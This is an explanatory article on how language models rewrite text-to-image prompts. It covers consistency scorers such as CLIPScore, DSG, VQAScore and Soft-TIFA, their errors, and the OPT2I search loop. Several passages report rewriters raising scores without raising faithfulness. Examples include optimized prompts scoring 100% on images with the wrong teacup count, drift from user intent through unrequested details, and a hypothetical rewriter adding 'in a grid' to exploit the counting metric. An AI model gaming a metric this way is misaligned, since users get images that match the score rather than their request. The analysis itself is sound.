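# Rewriting text-to-image prompts with language models to raise consistency scores

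## Why a language model rewrites image prompts

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. In many current systems, a language model first rewrites the user's prompt, usually making it longer and more specific, and the image model receives only the new version. Some systems also use another program to score how well each image matches the original request. They keep the rewrites whose images score best, and the image model itself doesn't change.

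The *user prompt* is the text the user typed. The *rewriter* is the language model that turns it into the *rewritten prompt*. The *scorer* is the model or pipeline that automatically computes a *consistency score*, a number for how well an image matches a text. The score estimates *faithfulness*, which is how well the image satisfies the user's request.

### From prompt and seed to image

Most leading image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains, using the prompt as a guide at every step. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes a typical design. A text encoder, in this case a full vision-language model, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, and a transformer uses those vectors to guide the denoising. The transformer works on a compressed version of the picture, 16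 times smaller along each side, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

The random starting noise, called the *seed*, strongly affects an image's layout, so one prompt gives different images with different seeds. In *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024) saw this in examples from OPT2I, their system and the first to run the scored loop described below. They also saw that a substantial rewording could change what the image model drew within a given layout. Because a single good image may be due entirely to a lucky seed, they generated four images per prompt and averaged the scores.

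The user's request reaches the image model only through the text encoder. The encoder turns two sentences that mean the same thing to a person into different vectors, which lead to different pictures, so the model may follow one wording but not the other.

### What goes wrong, and the prompts that test for it

Mañas and colleagues (2024) list the common failures as missing objects, wrong counts, attributes that are missing or applied to the wrong object (a black dog and a brown cat instead of a brown dog and a black cat), and objects in the wrong places. Missing objects have since become much rarer. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people check images from eight models element by element. Qwen-Image, one of the strongest, produced the requested objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time. *Everything in Its Place* (2026)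 also finds that spatial reasoning is the main weakness, and that models with stronger text encoders do better at it.

Small errors also add up. The prompts in *GenEval 2* contain three to ten elements each (objects, attributes including counts, and relations). The best model got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of the whole prompts. If each element independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of such prompts would be entirely correct, so independent errors could account for the low whole-prompt score.

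Wording affects how accurately image models count. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) tested requests for 1 to 100 objects. On a scale where 1 is a perfect count, the open model FLUX.2 [dev] scored 0.56 for requests of up to 25 objects of one kind and 0.08 for requests above 75, although detectors and human counters agree poorly on such crowded pictures. They offer a partial, geometric explanation. If an image has room for *M* distinguishable objects and the model places *n* objects at random, some land on the same spot and merge, and the expected loss is roughly *n*(*n* − 1)/2*M*. With 100 places, five objects lose a tenth of an object on average, while twenty lose nearly two. Orderly placement should reduce the loss, and among prompts that specified a layout, those asking for a grid scored best, at 0.45, against 0.31 for a scene and 0.32 for random placement. A rewriter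 could exploit this by adding "in a grid" to every request for many objects, whether or not the user wanted one.

*DynEval* (2026) also ranks counting among the hardest capabilities, and reports trouble with attributes that contradict ordinary experience, such as unusual size relationships. Even the newest systems mostly fail on deliberately hard prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) includes prompts for images such as a compass whose needle points toward the setting sun. The best dedicated image model it tested, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 23.9% of the tasks scored.

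Research on rewriting mostly uses four older collections of prompts:

- MSCOCO captions describe photographs of real scenes with common objects. Mañas and colleagues used 2,000 of them.
- PartiPrompts is a collection of 1,600 artificial and often unrealistic prompts, in categories that each stress a different ability.
- GenEval, which Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, introduced, has 553 short prompts about single objects, pairs of objects, counts, colors, positions and the assignment of colors to objects, and an object detector checks the images.
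- T2I-CompBench has about 6,000 prompts on combining elements. *FullFlow* (2026) samples it in eight categories: color, shape, texture, spatial, 3D spatial, non-spatial, numeracy and complex.

An easy prompt set leaves little room for rewriting to show a benefit. In the OPT2I experiments, about 40% of the MSCOCO captions had a perfect score before rewriting, compared with about 10% of the PartiPrompts. GenEval has the same problem with strong models. Human judges found that the four models Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art each got at least 94.8% of its prompts right after a language model rewrote them.

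### Why different words help the same model

Language models rewrite image prompts partly because what people type differs from the captions used to train image models. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, found a considerable gap between the two in logs holding about two million distinct prompts. Style words were common in those logs; "detailed" and "artstation", the name of an art website, were among the most frequent terms. Users had reason to include such words because, according to *Capability-aware Prompt Reformulation Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), good images on the web usually came with professional captions full of artists' names and photographic terms, and models trained on them favored prompts in that style. But *A User-Friendly Framework for Generating Model-Preferred Prompts in Text-to-Image Synthesis*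 (2024) showed, by comparing word counts, that novices' prompts were shorter and coarser than the training prompts.

Developers have since replaced many web captions with long descriptions that a vision-language model writes for each training image. Models trained this way are stronger overall, but short prompts no longer resemble the captions they learned from. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training the same image model on different mixes of long and short captions. They tested each version on GenEval's short prompts, which were left unchanged, repeated twelve times, or rewritten by a small language model.

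| Long captions in training | Original prompts | Repeated 12 times | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Repetition adds no information, yet it raises the score of the version trained only on long captions from 0.17 to 0.49. Much of that version's failure on short prompts was therefore due to their length. Length doesn't explain all of the benefit of rewriting, though, because the version trained only on short captions also gained from it. These were research models trained on a single image collection, and the size of the effect will differ elsewhere.

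Human judges also see a benefit in finished models. In the study by Kamath and colleagues, rewriting raised FLUX.1-dev from 73.1% to 95.3% correct on GenEval, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image rose from 93.1% to 96.7%. On the harder *GenEval 2* prompts, FLUX.1-dev went from 15.3% to 29.5% and the Gemini model only from 31.0% to 32.3%. The weaker model gained more on both benchmarks, but this doesn't establish that rewriting is useful only for weaker models.

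In *GenOlympiad*, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, and the share of tasks with every requirement met rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. The gain was largest for prompts that leave something to work out, such as a request for 23 dice that add up to 131. On those tasks, the share rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, presumably because the language model did the arithmetic and wrote the answer into the prompt. On spatial and 3D tasks, the share fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, and the score that gives partial credit barely changed.

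Rewording can also shift emphasis. Mañas and colleagues noticed that their successful rewrites often described a neglected object in more detail or moved it to the start of the sentence.

Prompt rewriting works on an image model available only through a company's interface. Most other ways to raise consistency, such as further training or changes to the network's internal attention steps, require access to the model's weights. Generating many images and picking the best one does not, but every image is still generated from the user's original wording.

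### Instruction, search and training

The simplest practice is to instruct a language model to expand the prompt, without scoring or otherwise checking the resulting picture. Zeng and colleagues, for example, asked for a descriptive paragraph that keeps every item in the original. Instructions vary considerably in how much freedom the model has. *PromptSMC* (2026) includes an instruction to "Rephrase without changing meaning or adding details", another not to change any objects, counts, colors or spatial relationships, and a third to make the prompt more detailed and descriptive while keeping its original intent.

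A second practice, used by OPT2I, is to run a separate search for each user prompt to find a rewrite whose images score well. This adds computation to every new request. *RAISE* (2026), a successor to OPT2I, combines several kinds of revision with tool-based checks of the prompt's requirements and reaches 0.94 on GenEval.

The third practice moves that cost into training. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling*, let a rewriter propose several versions of each training prompt, made an image from each with a frozen image model, and had a multimodal language model compare the images in pairs. Training then pushed the rewriter toward the winning versions. *APE* (2026) extends the approach to image editing, and the Qwen team trained a rewriter for Qwen-Image-2.0 on similar rewards. Once trained, such a rewriter can handle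 a new request in one pass, with no scoring. (The Qwen team also trained the image model itself on scores, which is a different remedy and needs the weights.)

A rewriter trained on a score sometimes does only slightly better than one given a plain instruction. In Chen and colleagues' tests, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.70 on GenEval with the user prompts, 0.74 with an instructed rewriter and 0.79 with the trained one. For object positions, the scores were 0.22, 0.54 and 0.58, so nearly all of the gain came from the instruction. In *GenOlympiad*, the instructed rewriter did better. PromptEnhancer-32B, a specially trained rewriter, barely changed GPT-Image-2.5's strict score, at 15.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol with a fixed instruction more than doubled it. The rewriter's capability may matter as much as whether it was trained for the task.

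### The scored loop in one example

One kind of scorer turns the user's prompt into yes/no questions and has another model answer them from the image. For the prompt "A ginger cat is sleeping next to the window," Mañas and colleagues list five questions: is there a cat, is it ginger, is it sleeping, is there a window, and is the cat next to the window? The outcomes below are hypothetical.

The image model makes four images from the user prompt, with four seeds. Two pass all five questions. The other two show a ginger cat asleep on a sofa with no window, so they fail the last two questions and score 0.6. The average is (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.8. The rewriter receives the prompt, its score and the answers to the questions, with an instruction to write versions that keep the meaning and score higher. It produces "Beside a tall window streaked with rain, a ginger cat lies asleep." All four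 new images have the window, but in one the cat is awake, so the average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.95. The system adds the new prompt and its score to the history, and the rewriter tries again using both attempts. The loop ends when a prompt gets a perfect score or when the system reaches its *prompt budget*, the number of rewrites it may try.

The scorer compares each image with the user's original prompt, not the rewritten one. Otherwise, the rewriter could raise the score by removing details, because an image can more easily match a simple prompt such as "a cat".

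The user did not ask for rain, however. None of the five questions concerns the weather, so the unrequested rain does not itself lower the score. The user may have pictured a sunny afternoon, or may have left the weather open on purpose to see what came back. A user's *intent* includes these unstated wishes, and a departure from it is called *drift*. The score therefore doesn't show whether the rewritten prompt keeps the user's intent.

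The other question is whether a higher score means a more faithful image. In the OPT2I experiments, all the optimized prompts for the user prompt "four teacups surrounding a kettle" scored 100%, but the images still had the wrong number of teacups.

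## What a consistency score measures

No scorer measures faithfulness directly, so an image with the wrong number of teacups can score 100%. A scorer compares two vectors, tallies the answers to a list of questions, or uses a judgment from a large multimodal model. These methods make different mistakes, so a ten-point rise means different things on different scorers.

### CLIPScore, whole and decomposed

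CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Its developers trained them together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors, called embeddings. *CLIPScore* (2021) turned that similarity into a score for image captions that needs no human-written captions for comparison. Researchers later used it the other way round, to judge an image against a prompt. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula:

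CLIPScore(*c*, *v*) = 2.5 × max(cos(*c*, *v*), 0)

Here *c* is the embedding of the text and *v* is the embedding of the image. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Negative cosines become zero, and the factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale, so scores range from 0 to 2.5. For example, a cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75.

CLIPScore has no fixed value that indicates a correct image. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a score of 0.3 is low for a realistic image but high for pixel art. Rewriting a prompt in a way that changes the image's style could therefore change the score, even if the same objects stay in the same places.

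CLIP's text embeddings also behave much like a bag of words, so "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" have nearly the same embedding. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, using Winoground, a test in which each item has two images and two captions. A scorer gets full credit for an item only if it picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. People get full credit on 85.5% of items, random scores on 16.7%, and CLIPScore on 7.8%. CLIPScore got full credit on none of the items that involve negation.

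Mañas and colleagues found in early experiments that a single number was too coarse to guide a rewriter. They therefore split the prompt into noun phrases, computed a CLIPScore for each, and averaged the results. For the prompt "a bike lying on the ground, covered in snow", the phrases are "a bike", "the ground" and "snow". The rewriter receives all three scores, so it can give the snow more prominence if "snow" scores lowest.

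This *decomposed CLIPScore* drops the words between the nouns. An image of a bike standing upright on bare ground, with snow on a distant hill, contains everything on the list. Another example from Mañas and colleagues asks for concentric squares that fade from yellow on the outside to deep orange on the inside. The phrases are "concentric squares", "yellow", "outside", "deep orange" and "inside", and an image with the two colors swapped would match them equally well. Mañas and colleagues also tried a hierarchical version that followed the sentence's grammatical structure, but it brought no improvement.

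### Turning the prompt into questions

The scorer in the ginger-cat example belongs to a second family. A language model writes questions and the answers expected for a correct image, and a visual question answering (VQA) model answers the questions from the image. The score is the share of the VQA model's answers that match the expected ones.

*TIFA* (2023) made this approach popular and came with a benchmark of about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. Some of its questions overlap. For a prompt about a chair in the corner on a boat, one question asks whether this is a boat and another asks what type of vehicle it is. Such duplicates give one part of a prompt extra weight in the score. Cho and colleagues had experts check the questions for 30 prompts and found that 65.4% of TIFA's questions were unique and 78.5% asked about only one fact.

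Their own method, the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), raised those figures to 97.5% and 96.5%. It is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning suggested how to break a sentence into its smallest true-or-false statements. A language model first lists these statements, which cover objects, attributes, relations and features of the whole image such as its style. It then turns each statement into a yes/no question and finally records which questions make sense only if the answer to another is yes.

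The bike prompt gives three questions. The first asks whether there is a bike. The second asks whether the bike is lying on the ground, the third whether it is covered in snow, and both depend on the first. Suppose the image model makes four images (the answers here are invented):

| Image | Bike? | On the ground? | Covered in snow? | DSG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy bike on its side | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
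| Bike on its side, no snow | yes | yes | no | 0.67 |
| Snowy bike, upright | yes | no | yes | 0.67 |
| Snowy scooter on its side | no | yes, counted as no | yes, counted as no | 0 |

The average is (1 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0)/4, or about 0.58. Without the dependency rule, the scooter would score 0.67 for being on the ground and covered in snow, and the average would be 0.75. VQA models do give such contradictory answers. In one case from Cho and colleagues, a VQA model answered that an image contained no car but that the car was playing soccer.

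Dependent questions could be dropped instead of counted as failures, but a missing object would then lower the score less. For the prompt about a ginger cat asleep next to a window, an image with the window but no cat passes one of DSG's five questions and scores 0.2. Dropping the three questions about whether the cat is ginger, asleep and next to the window would leave one pass out of two, or 0.5. Cho and colleagues found that the choice hardly affected how well overall scores tracked human ratings, but it did matter for individual questions. The best VQA model matched human answers 73.8% of the time with the standard rule, 71.4% when dependent questions were dropped and 65.2% with no rule.

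#### Bad questions

The language model that writes the questions can misread the prompt. Mañas and colleagues report that "A horse and several cows feed on hay" led to the question "Is the horse on the hay?" An image of a horse standing on a bale would pass this question, but one of a horse eating from a rack would not. They also list a prompt about a long hot dog with toppings, for which one question is whether the hot dog is hot.

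Such errors are uncommon for ordinary captions. In the check of 30 prompts, 92.2% of the DSG questions corresponded to something in the prompt, and the questions covered every part of each prompt. Sentences whose meaning depends on who does what are harder to turn into questions. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", Lin and colleagues got questions such as "is the someone talking on the phone?", which don't distinguish between the two people.

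#### Wrong answers

Even when the questions are good, the score can still be wrong if the VQA model answers them incorrectly. In an example from Mañas and colleagues, the prompt described a bowl of tomatoes next to a flower, and the VQA model counted a bouquet made of tomatoes as the flower.

The match with human answers, 73.8% overall, also varied widely by kind of question. PaLI, the Google model behind that figure, matched human answers on 83.6% of questions about color, 67.4% of those about counts and 13.7% of those about written text. On text questions, it answered yes for almost any image with some lettering in it. InstructBLIP, the VQA model that Mañas and colleagues used for DSG, matched human answers on only 63.6% of counting questions, which probably explains why the teacups passed.

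These older models tended to err by answering yes. The image model Stable Diffusion 2.1 got an average DSG score of 80.5% when PaLI answered the questions, but 59.1% when humans answered them. Lin and colleagues found that another model, LLaVA-1.5, answered yes to 80% of the DSG questions on Winoground for which the right answer was no. Newer VQA models are much better, but scores from 2023 and 2024 are probably too high.

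### One question about the whole prompt

VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced, does away with the list. It puts the entire prompt into one question, "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no," and takes the probability that the VQA model assigns to the word "Yes":

VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, question containing the text)

A probability carries more information than a yes-or-no answer. A borderline image might get 0.55 and an obvious match 0.98, though both would count as a yes. Keeping the sentence whole also preserves relations that a list of questions can lose. VQAScore got full credit on 29.8% of Winoground items and DSG on 15.5% when both used LLaVA-1.5 to answer. CLIP-FlanT5, Lin and colleagues' own VQA model, raised VQAScore to 46.0%, still far below the human score of 85.5%.

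A single score doesn't show which part of the prompt the image fails to match. If the bike image gets 0.3, the problem could be the bike, its position or the snow, and a rewriter has to guess which.

Soft-TIFA, from Kamath and colleagues, combines the two ideas. It asks one question per element of the prompt and takes the probability of each right answer. There are two ways to average the probabilities. If a prompt has three elements with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.67, a fair estimate of how much of the prompt is in the image. The geometric mean, the cube root of the product, is 0.45. It falls sharply when any one element is missing, so it is a better measure of whether the image as a whole is right.

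### Multimodal models as judges

A large multimodal model can also judge images by following written instructions. It can score a single image (*pointwise* judging) or pick the better of two (*pairwise* judging). *T2I-Eval-R1* (2025) trains a judge that can do both.

A pointwise score can be compared across prompts and over time, but the judge's instructions often cover more than consistency. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) used as one of its targets LLMGrader, a judge that makes a holistic assessment, so a prettier image could score higher without being any closer to the request. Pairwise judging needs no fixed scale, but a win only means that the other image was worse, so one image still wins when both show three teacups instead of the four requested.

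The best current automatic judges agree closely with people on narrow questions. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu and colleagues found that the automatic pass/fail decisions matched the majority vote of three annotators on 348 of 365 questions, or 95.3%. Agreement was about the same for easy and hard questions, and depended more on how the judge was set up. On 117 questions that required evidence from the image, a strong model asked directly agreed with people 68.4% of the time, so it can be wrong on almost a third of such questions. Adding a step that grounded the answer in that evidence raised agreement to 91.5%.

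Three different judge models agreed with each other on more than 96% of the 365 questions, so the choice among them matters less. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because they may make the same mistakes. The comparison with human answers is stronger evidence.

### What is there and what should not be

Nearly all these scorers check whether requested things are present, but few check whether unrequested things are absent. DSG doesn't check for additions because Cho and colleagues wanted its questions to cover everything in the prompt and nothing else, so they instructed the language model not to list anything the prompt didn't explicitly describe. An image of the snow-covered bike still passes all three questions if there is also a dog beside the bike and a billboard behind it.

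The other methods also don't reliably detect content that the prompt didn't mention. Decomposed CLIPScore checks for the noun phrases in the prompt. VQAScore measures whether the image shows a snowy bike on the ground, which is still true if the image also shows a dog. Extra content may lower a CLIPScore slightly by shifting the image embedding, but a change of style or lighting could cause the same shift.

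Some prompts do rule things out. A request for two dogs excludes a third, and a user can write that no people should appear, though CLIPScore's score of zero on negation suggests that such wording won't always help. People also tend to read an unstated "only" into a request. In Cho and colleagues' tests, one prompt was for a sign that says "no dogs". The VQA model accepted an image of a sign, but the human annotators rejected it, apparently because they took the question to mean that the sign should say "no dogs" and nothing more.

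Scorers also miss visual defects that no one would think to rule out in a prompt. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were for the same prompt, but one was clean and the other had visible artifacts. A multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether images match their prompts gave both images the same score in 149 pairs, and a scorer based on an object detector did so in 143. A tie is reasonable if the score is only meant to measure whether, for example, a handbag is to the left of a toaster, but a user would still object if the handbag were misshapen.

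Checks for absence are rare because the things a prompt doesn't ask for can't all be listed. The practical remedy is to pick a few likely additions in advance and check for those. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) does this with four yes/no questions about unrequested visual styles, which a multimodal model answers for every evaluation image, whatever the prompt. The paper also has a second model answer the same element-by-element questions as the first. This can catch wrong answers, but not problems that none of the questions cover.

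### When the score runs out of room

A consistency score saturates when so many images already get the maximum that there is little room left to measure improvement. In the 2024 OPT2I experiments, the MSCOCO captions started with an average DSG score of 86.54%, so no method could have raised it by more than 13.46 points.

The captions that already had perfect scores, about 40% of the total, also lower the average gain because each contributes a gain of zero. With Llama 2 as the rewriter and LDM-2.1 as the image model, OPT2I gained 11.21 points over all the captions, and 18.63 points when Mañas and colleagues left out those with perfect scores. The zeros account for the difference, since 11.21 divided by the remaining 60% is about 18.7. A reported improvement is therefore hard to interpret without the starting score.

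Some of those perfect scores were probably undeserved, because VQA models of that period answered yes too often. In those cases, the search would have stopped with errors still in the images.

Decomposed CLIPScore doesn't have this ceiling, because no image gets near its maximum. Mañas and colleagues report its gains as a percentage of the starting score, but they report DSG gains in points, because a DSG score is already a percentage and can start at zero. The gains on the two metrics are therefore not comparable.

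Harder prompts leave more room for improvement. Kim and colleagues used 64 difficult prompts from PartiPrompts with the image model SDXL-Turbo, and the average DSG score before rewriting was 0.475, while LLMGrader started at 86.0 on a set of simple prompts. The starting score also depends on which VQA model answers the questions. When Kim and colleagues used a different VQA model with the same prompts and image model, the starting score was 0.504, so the choice of VQA model alone can change the score by about 0.03.

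### How well scorers agree with people

Two early studies reached different conclusions about whether DSG agrees with people better than CLIPScore does. Cho and colleagues collected human ratings from 1 to 5 for images from 160 prompts and computed each score's rank correlation with the ratings, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. The correlation was 0.57 for DSG, 0.43 for TIFA and 0.28 for CLIPScore. Lin and colleagues used images from the same 160 prompts but counted how often each scorer ordered pairs of images as people did. DSG did so about as often as CLIPScore (54.3% and 54.1%), while judges based on GPT-4V reached 64% and VQAScore reached 71.2%. The studies also used different VQA models for DSG, and either this or the different measures of agreement could explain the conflicting results.

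*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) tested whether a score ranks images correctly as errors accumulate, which is closer to what prompt rewriting needs. TIFA and DSG did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on errors that image models made naturally. *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined how the prompts, human annotations and evaluation task affect such comparisons, and cautions against looking at only part of the data. VQAScore does have some practical support. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (Li, 2024) reports that using it to choose among three to nine candidate images was two to three times as effective at raising human ratings as using PickScore or ImageReward, two scorers trained on human preferences.

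*GenEval 2* provides a more recent comparison, using images from eight models and answers from Qwen3-VL, a VQA model from 2025. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that an image people judged correct scores higher than one they judged incorrect. Guessing gives 50%. Images made from original prompts and images made from rewritten prompts are in separate rows, but the scorer always used the original prompt.

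| Images made from | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | VQAScore | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 94.2 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 91.2 |
| Rewritten prompt | 94.4 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 91.2 |
| Either (all images) | 94.5 | 93.0 | 92.4 | 91.6 |

VQAScore loses three points on images from rewritten prompts, which are the images a rewriting system has to score, while Soft-TIFA stays about the same. Using GPT-4o, a larger proprietary model, did not help VQAScore, which reached 91.2% overall.

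These high figures probably overstate the scorers' reliability a little. Kamath and colleagues built the *GenEval 2* prompts from templates, so they could build the questions from the same templates and miss nothing. Questions written from a user's free text can miss details or contain other errors. The *GenEval 2* prompts also vary in length, and image models usually get long prompts wrong, so a scorer can raise its agreement just by giving those prompts lower scores. This doesn't help in a search over rewrites, where every image is scored against the same user prompt.

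AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their level. On the original *GenEval 2* prompts, human annotators gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 31.0%, while its average Soft-TIFA score with the geometric mean was 44.6%. With the arithmetic mean, the average was 82.8%, much closer to the 84.4% of individual elements that people accepted.

A score's agreement with human judgments can also fall as image models change. When Kamath and colleagues tried VQA models from three different dates, VQAScore agreed well with people on image models older than the VQA model and less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, perhaps because it uses simple questions, which are easier to answer about unfamiliar kinds of images.

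The original GenEval matched human judgment on 83% of images at its release, but by 2025 it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4% where people gave 93.1%. Its object detector was trained on MSCOCO photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. In one case, the detector labeled a table from a 2025 image model as a bench, and the image failed. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem. Of 227 images that the GenEval detector had failed, GPT-5.5 judged 190 to be correct. That audit covered only failed images, so it could not have found images that passed by mistake.

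Such errors also distort comparisons of scores before and after rewriting. On GenEval, rewriting raised FLUX.1-dev's automatic score by 16.7 points and its human score by 22.2, so the automatic scorer understated the benefit. The same scorer overstated the benefit for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, whose automatic score rose by 6.7 points and human score by 3.6.

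## Searching for a higher-scoring prompt, one request at a time

A scorer that makes mistakes can still guide a search, as long as better images tend to get higher scores. OPT2I runs such a search from scratch for every user prompt.

Mañas and colleagues based OPT2I on OPRO, a 2023 method in which a language model improves a text using earlier versions and their scores. OPRO searches for one instruction that works across a set of examples, but OPT2I tries to improve the wording of each image request separately and carries nothing over to the next.

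### The objective and the loop

The aim is to find the rewritten prompt whose images have the highest expected score:

*p̂* = argmax over *p* in *P* of E[*S*(*p*₀, *I*)], where *I* is an image made from *p*

Here *p*₀ is the user prompt, *P* is the set of paraphrases that the rewriter can produce, *S* is the consistency score, and E is the average over all possible seeds, which OPT2I estimates from four images. The formula restricts the search to paraphrases, but in practice OPT2I only instructs the rewriter to keep the meaning, and no step in the loop checks whether it did.

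Mañas and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "a horse riding an astronaut". The scorer asks three questions: is there a horse, is there an astronaut, and is the horse riding the astronaut? The original wording passes the first two and fails the third, for a score of 0.67. A round of the search then goes as follows, if all four images fail in the same way:

1. The system stores the prompt with its score, converted to a whole number from 0 to 100 (here 67), and the result for each question.
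2. The rewriter receives the user prompt, this history and an instruction to write five paraphrases that keep the meaning and score higher. The instruction tells it to concentrate on whatever is failing, and to "favor substitutions and reorderings over additions".
3. The image model makes four images from each paraphrase, 20 in all, with the same four seeds as before where the model allows it.
4. The scorer checks every image against the three original questions and averages the results for each paraphrase.
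5. The system ranks all the prompts tried so far and keeps the best five in the history, from lowest to highest score. The user prompt can drop out of this list, but it stays in the instruction.

The successful rewrite begins "A horse mounted on top of an astronaut" and adds that the horse has its legs around the astronaut's body. It passes all three questions, so the search stops. The new wording makes explicit which of the two is on top, which the original indicated only through word order.

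### The 2024 results

Mañas and colleagues allowed up to 30 rounds of five rewrites, so a full search tried 150 rewrites and made 600 images for one user prompt. The rewriter was Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version) or GPT-3.5. Of the two image models, LDM-2.1 encoded prompts with CLIP's text encoder and CDM-M with T5-XXL, a stronger language model. Besides the 2,000 MSCOCO captions, they tested 185 PartiPrompts from four of the hardest categories.

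The table gives the average gain of the best prompt found over the user prompt. Gains in decomposed CLIPScore (dCS) are percentages of the starting score, and gains in DSG are points out of 100.

| Rewriter and image model | MSCOCO, dCS | PartiPrompts, dCS | MSCOCO, DSG | PartiPrompts, DSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, LDM-2.1 | 11.9% | 10.3% | 11.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5, LDM-2.1 | 10.4% | 9.3% | 10.9 | 19.8 |
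| Llama 2, CDM-M | 12.2% | 12.1% | 11.1 | 24.9 |

The headline gains are 12.2% on MSCOCO and 24.9 points on PartiPrompts. They overstate the effect of feedback, since best-of-N paraphrasing, which writes 150 paraphrases without feedback and keeps the best, gained 22.2 points on PartiPrompts. The gains are also calculated from the same scores used to choose the winning prompt, so new seeds would probably give somewhat lower scores.

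The search raised scores more than simply making more images from the user prompt. Mañas and colleagues made 600 images per PartiPrompt with each method and kept only those with the highest DSG scores. The images kept from OPT2I scored higher than those from the user prompt. Those from unguided paraphrases scored lowest, possibly because some paraphrases differed too much from the request.

The rewrites also made the images more varied but a little less like photographs, partly because some rewrites changed the artistic style. Mañas and colleagues compared the images with real photographs on precision, which is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, which is the share of the variety in real images that the generated ones cover. With Llama 2, LDM-2.1 and DSG, precision fell from 81.6% to 79.0% and recall rose from 47.2% to 54.4%. With decomposed CLIPScore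 instead of DSG, precision fell further, to 70.7%. FID, a standard measure of the overall distance from real images, stayed about the same or improved.

With DSG as the scorer, searches often ended early on a perfect score, after 7.3 rounds on average for MSCOCO and 20.3 for PartiPrompts. On V100 GPUs, which were already old in 2024, this took about 10 minutes per prompt for MSCOCO and 28 for PartiPrompts. Those searches generated roughly 150 and 400 images per prompt, at about four seconds per image, including the scoring and rewriting. A search on decomposed CLIPScore would normally run all 30 rounds, because no image gets near the maximum score.

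### What the rewriter learns from the feedback

Detailed feedback should help, as the horse and astronaut example shows. DSG's third question identifies the failed relation, whereas decomposed CLIPScore would check only for the horse and the astronaut, so the rewriter would get no feedback that anything was wrong. Complex prompts contain more such relations and attributes, so they should benefit more.

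The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. On PartiPrompts, the gains with DSG look about twice as large as those with decomposed CLIPScore, and Mañas and colleagues take this as evidence that complex prompts need the more detailed score. But the two gains are in different units. With Llama 2 and LDM-2.1, paraphrasing without any feedback also gained more with DSG (19.2 points) than with decomposed CLIPScore (8.0%), and better feedback can't explain that difference. The search added 3.0 points beyond paraphrasing with DSG and 2.3% with decomposed CLIPScore.

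With decomposed CLIPScore on PartiPrompts, telling the rewriter to prioritize the lowest-scoring objects raised the gain slightly, from 9.7% to 10.3%. Also asking it to reason briefly about the earlier prompts, or to use simple words that describe the image's structure, brought no further improvement.

The number of rounds mattered more. A search limited to a fixed number of prompts has to divide them between *exploration*, trying many different wordings based on the same results, and *exploitation*, building on the wordings that have worked so far. Using more rounds with fewer rewrites in each shifts the balance toward exploitation. In one test, the rewriter was given the results for the user prompt and then wrote all 150 rewrites at once. This gained 19.7 DSG points on PartiPrompts, hardly more than the 19.2 from paraphrasing with no feedback, while 30 rounds of five rewrites gained 22.2.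 Results from a single prompt are evidently a poor guide to which wordings will work. Running 150 rounds of one rewrite each also did worse than a more even division, perhaps because every new attempt stayed close to the last few.

The choice of language model also affects the balance. GPT-3.5 was generally the stronger model at the time, but it raised scores less than Llama 2 did. Its rewrites were shorter and closer in meaning to the user prompt, so it probably explored less. Another possible explanation, which Mañas and colleagues point out, is that they developed the instructions on Llama 2. If the first explanation is right, a rewriter raises scores partly by moving further from what the user typed.

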